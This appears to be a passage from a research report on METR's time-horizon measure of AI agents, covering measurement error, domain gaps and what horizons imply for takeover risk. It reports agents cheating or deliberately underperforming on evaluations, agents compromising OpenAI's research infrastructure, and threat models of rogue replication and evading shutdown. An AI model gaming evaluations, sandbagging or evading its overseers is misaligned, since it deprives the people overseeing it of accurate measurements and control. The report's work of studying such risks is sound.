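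Excluding failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can be assigned a short time because one person finished it quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size and point in opposite directions, so there is little basis for adjusting the 12-hour figure up or down.

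Even the easiest tasks can distort the result. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and the curve flattens to fit those failures. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Across the reasonable curves that METR tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR replies that reasonable choices generally give results within its published intervals, which are already very wide.

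Anyone who needs an agent to be reliable might prefer a 99% horizon. Extending GPT-5's 2025 curve that far gives about 30 seconds, but the figure depends almost entirely on the shape assumed for the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could change the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

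Cheating is harder to account for in a margin of error. The estimated time horizon will be too long if METR misses a case of cheating, and too short if an agent deliberately underperforms. METR removed or revised some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were easy to exploit, and in early 2026 it reported better automated monitors for both kinds of behaviour. Undetected cases matter most among the longest tasks, where a few results have a large effect on the estimate.

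### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Many of these errors affect all models in roughly the same way. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

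An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose METR gave only its harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them in half the time an ordinary expert would need. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours would then be a true rise from 1 hour to 32. That is five doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter. These numbers are invented, but ErnestScribbler identifies this as a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data, and has asked METR for the data to check it.

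Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks rank models reasonably well but can't show how fast AI is progressing unless their scale is linear in capability. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of this problem with item-response theory, the statistical approach behind many standardised exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability at the same time. They applied it to 26 AI models and let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend where the data required.

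For most task lengths, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's two alternative models also predicted held-out results better than their baseline, an improved version of METR's method, on all 12 measures they used.

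The improvement was largest for models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves were nearly the same, so the finding casts little doubt on the most recent horizons. But it makes doubling times that start in 2023 harder to interpret, because they begin in the part of the scale where minutes are least informative.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of the models' abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's chart. That suggests the chart is a good record of progress on this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. METR reports that an exponential trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It also reports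 that it has seen no slowdown that would justify fitting a curve that levels off.

The pattern may not continue on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly beyond the old limit of about 30 hours, and a horizon of a working week depends on tasks in that range. Checking this with measured human times would be expensive, because four people attempting a single 40-hour task would put in 160 hours of skilled work, and some might not finish.

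## What task length shows about dangerous planning

A time horizon of a working week is good evidence that a model can carry out a long chain of dependent steps. METR's tasks test the other three parts of the 2023 definition of long-horizon planning less well.

| Part of the definition | What METR's tasks contain |
|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | Coherent pieces of work that people couldn't easily split up |
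| Planning across domains | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Obstacles and adversaries | Bugs and dead ends, but no back-and-forth with another person |
| New settings, with little trial and error | Mostly private tasks, but of a kind that developers can train on |

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, listed what he thought people misunderstood about time horizons. He explained that a horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and stressed that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for work at a screen.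 Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

These ratios come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used less robust data than the software work, and the gaps may have narrowed since. The gaps still matter for planning because a plan that crosses domains can fail in the weakest one. An agent that has to write a program, navigate an unfamiliar website and negotiate a discount with a supplier needs all three skills. A good planner would look for ways to avoid relying on its weakest skills, and a software-only test can't show whether a model does that.

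Kwa also points out that most projects lasting months require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. The tasks therefore do not show whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

### Planning well or making fewer slips

A longer horizon might come from better plans or from fewer mistakes in carrying them out. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of the mistakes: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. One reason this might hold is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. Each agent then has a half-life h, equal to its 50% horizon, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

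p = 2^(−t/h).

GPT-5 has a half-life of 137 minutes, so an 8-hour task is 3.5 half-lives long. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, therefore predicts a success rate of about 9%, while METR's curve gives 26%. The formula also puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was about 25. GPT-5 thus did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and better on long ones.

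Newer models don't fit a constant failure rate either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord dropped the constant rate that year and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. It also cites an analysis by Hamilton that replaces Ord's formula with exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale. A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and anything lower means a falling one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply a κ of about 0.67.

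*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that horizon curves can't establish that agents get steadier once they are well into a task. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It will complete 45% of 4-hour tasks and 36% of 8-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that fit the 4-hour result would predict 20% for the 8-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easy tasks. Running the same tasks repeatedly can show whether such a pattern comes from differences between tasks or from agents getting steadier. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which suggests that differences between tasks account for at least part of the pattern.

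Studies that measure task length in steps instead of human minutes also disagree about how success declines as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell by a constant proportion with each step, across nine models and 10,664 runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a faster decline for most of its ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks. A constant proportional decline would imply 33% on tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. Yet average success across the ten models was about the same on "long" tasks (50.5%) as on "very long" ones (52.1%), which is hard to reconcile with an accelerating decline.

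*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates execution by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they need. The models still failed as simple tasks got longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. The length of task a model can complete could therefore grow tenfold without any improvement in its planning.

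Sinha and colleagues also found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before acting reduced it.

Dangerous planning includes carrying the plan out, so poor execution is a protection, but it may not last. If a model already makes good plans and only makes mistakes carrying them out, better error-checking could quickly let it complete longer harmful plans, though this won't help a model that plans badly very much.

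### Tasks without an answer key

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation requires deciding which question is worth asking and foreseeing how people might misread the answer. This is closer than most coding to "strategising", which the EU Code lists alongside planning. Neither task tests forecasting, the third ability in the same item.

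Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal reported that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two findings may differ partly because a competently made evaluation can still be of no use to METR. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

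Poor judgment would handicap a model pursuing a harmful plan of its own, because nobody would give it automatic tests and it would have to notice for itself when a promising approach had stopped working.

### How much shorter horizons are in real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data contradict the time-horizon trend. He compares the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the METR-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

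The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Fitting METR's type of curve to those shares gives a rough check on Naam's figure.

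| 2026 | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are the less reliable of the two, because they are far shorter than any task in the table. But 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right.

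The argument depends heavily on the choice of 80%, though. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months. Its 80% horizon hardly moved, so OpenAI's agents are getting better at long tasks but are not yet reliable on short ones. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon and METR's horizon of a working week differ by a factor of about 18.

Success also depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

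One of the three objections Naam lists to his argument is that he relies on an unsuitable index. His METR-based figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and were not measured by METR. This is a fair criticism, but even if the conversion were too high by a factor of three, an 11-fold gap would remain at OpenAI.

Another explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could explain some of the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company. It is a weaker explanation for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

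The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. If a fifth of the tasks that staff hand to agents can't be done as requested, no model can complete more than 80% of them. If a tenth are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Kwa similarly notes that if 2% of the tasks in METR's own suite were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

But a model with a harmful plan would also run into ambiguous instructions and steps that can't be done. METR has long found that agents do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. In 2025, it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, and the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review, according to its progress report for that summer. The gap Naam describes is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the success rate chosen.

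### Working with a supervisor

OpenAI's October figures count only work done without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks between January and July needed at least one intervention, and that high-level planning remained rare. Researchers evidently find agents worth the trouble, since some spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

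Agents can complete far larger projects when a person supervises them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A translation has an unusually clear goal, since the new program should do what the old one did. The engineer was also there to correct mistakes, so the project provides little evidence of how long Claude could have worked alone.

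Supervised performance is the more relevant measure for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can correct an agent just as an engineer can, while unsupervised performance matters more for loss of control. The figures in Naam's argument are therefore more reassuring about a misaligned model acting alone than about a capable person using a model.

### When somebody resists

Task length is harder to use as a measure of how agents would fare against adversaries. In November 2025, METR noted that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It expected that agents trying to survive without human help would need to be much more reliable, because the police and fraud investigators would be looking for them.

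Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents got past some defences, but OpenAI detected them. A time horizon would not have predicted either result, because it doesn't measure how an agent copes with people trying to stop it.

### From hours to a risk judgment

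METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can use a model's time horizon to judge how dangerous it is. METR considered two developments that it thinks would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in capabilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to either.

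The newer model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated that, if the trend held, OpenAI's models could reach 13 hours 25 minutes within six months, by April 2026. This estimate used a growth rate near the top of the plausible range and allowed for the chance that OpenAI had had an equally good model 60 days earlier. Most other methods gave estimates below 20 hours, a level that METR still considered too low for catastrophic risk by either route. As a check, METR gave the model two programming projects that it thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, one of them a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each.

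METR's case against a tenfold speed-up rested partly on the time people spend checking AI-written code. If checking takes a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken, the work can go at most ten times faster, even if the AI writes it instantly. METR thought checking would take longer than that in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation with very little oversight.

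METR gave 20 hours as a level it considered safe, not as the point where danger begins. The best models passed it within a year. A 40-hour horizon doesn't show that either development has occurred, but evaluators can no longer use METR's 2025 argument to rule them out.

Repeating METR's projection from a 40-hour horizon doesn't help much. METR's worst case was about five times the horizon it had measured, which here would be 200 hours, or five working weeks. Few tasks of that length exist, so it is hard to say what a 200-hour horizon would mean. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on its January 2026 suite as unreliable, and Kwa warns that reasonable ways of extrapolating to very long tasks could give quite different trends.

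Only the part of the 2025 argument about reliability and real-world performance remains. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 10 hours on benchmark tasks and, judging by the OpenAI data, a far shorter one in daily work. These shorter horizons are still evidence against both threats, but the argument now rests almost entirely on them, and the gap in reliability and real-world performance could close as models improve.

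METR has since begun to measure one of the threats directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

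METR's tenfold threshold concerns how fast researchers work, while the assessment estimates how fast models improve, which also depends on computing power, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. In early November the company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. METR (2026) judged that one of the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain.

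For other loss-of-control risks, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes asking whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The answer depends on the developer as well as the model. A company that watches its agents closely and limits their access could be safer with a model that has a 40-hour time horizon than a careless company with a 10-hour one.
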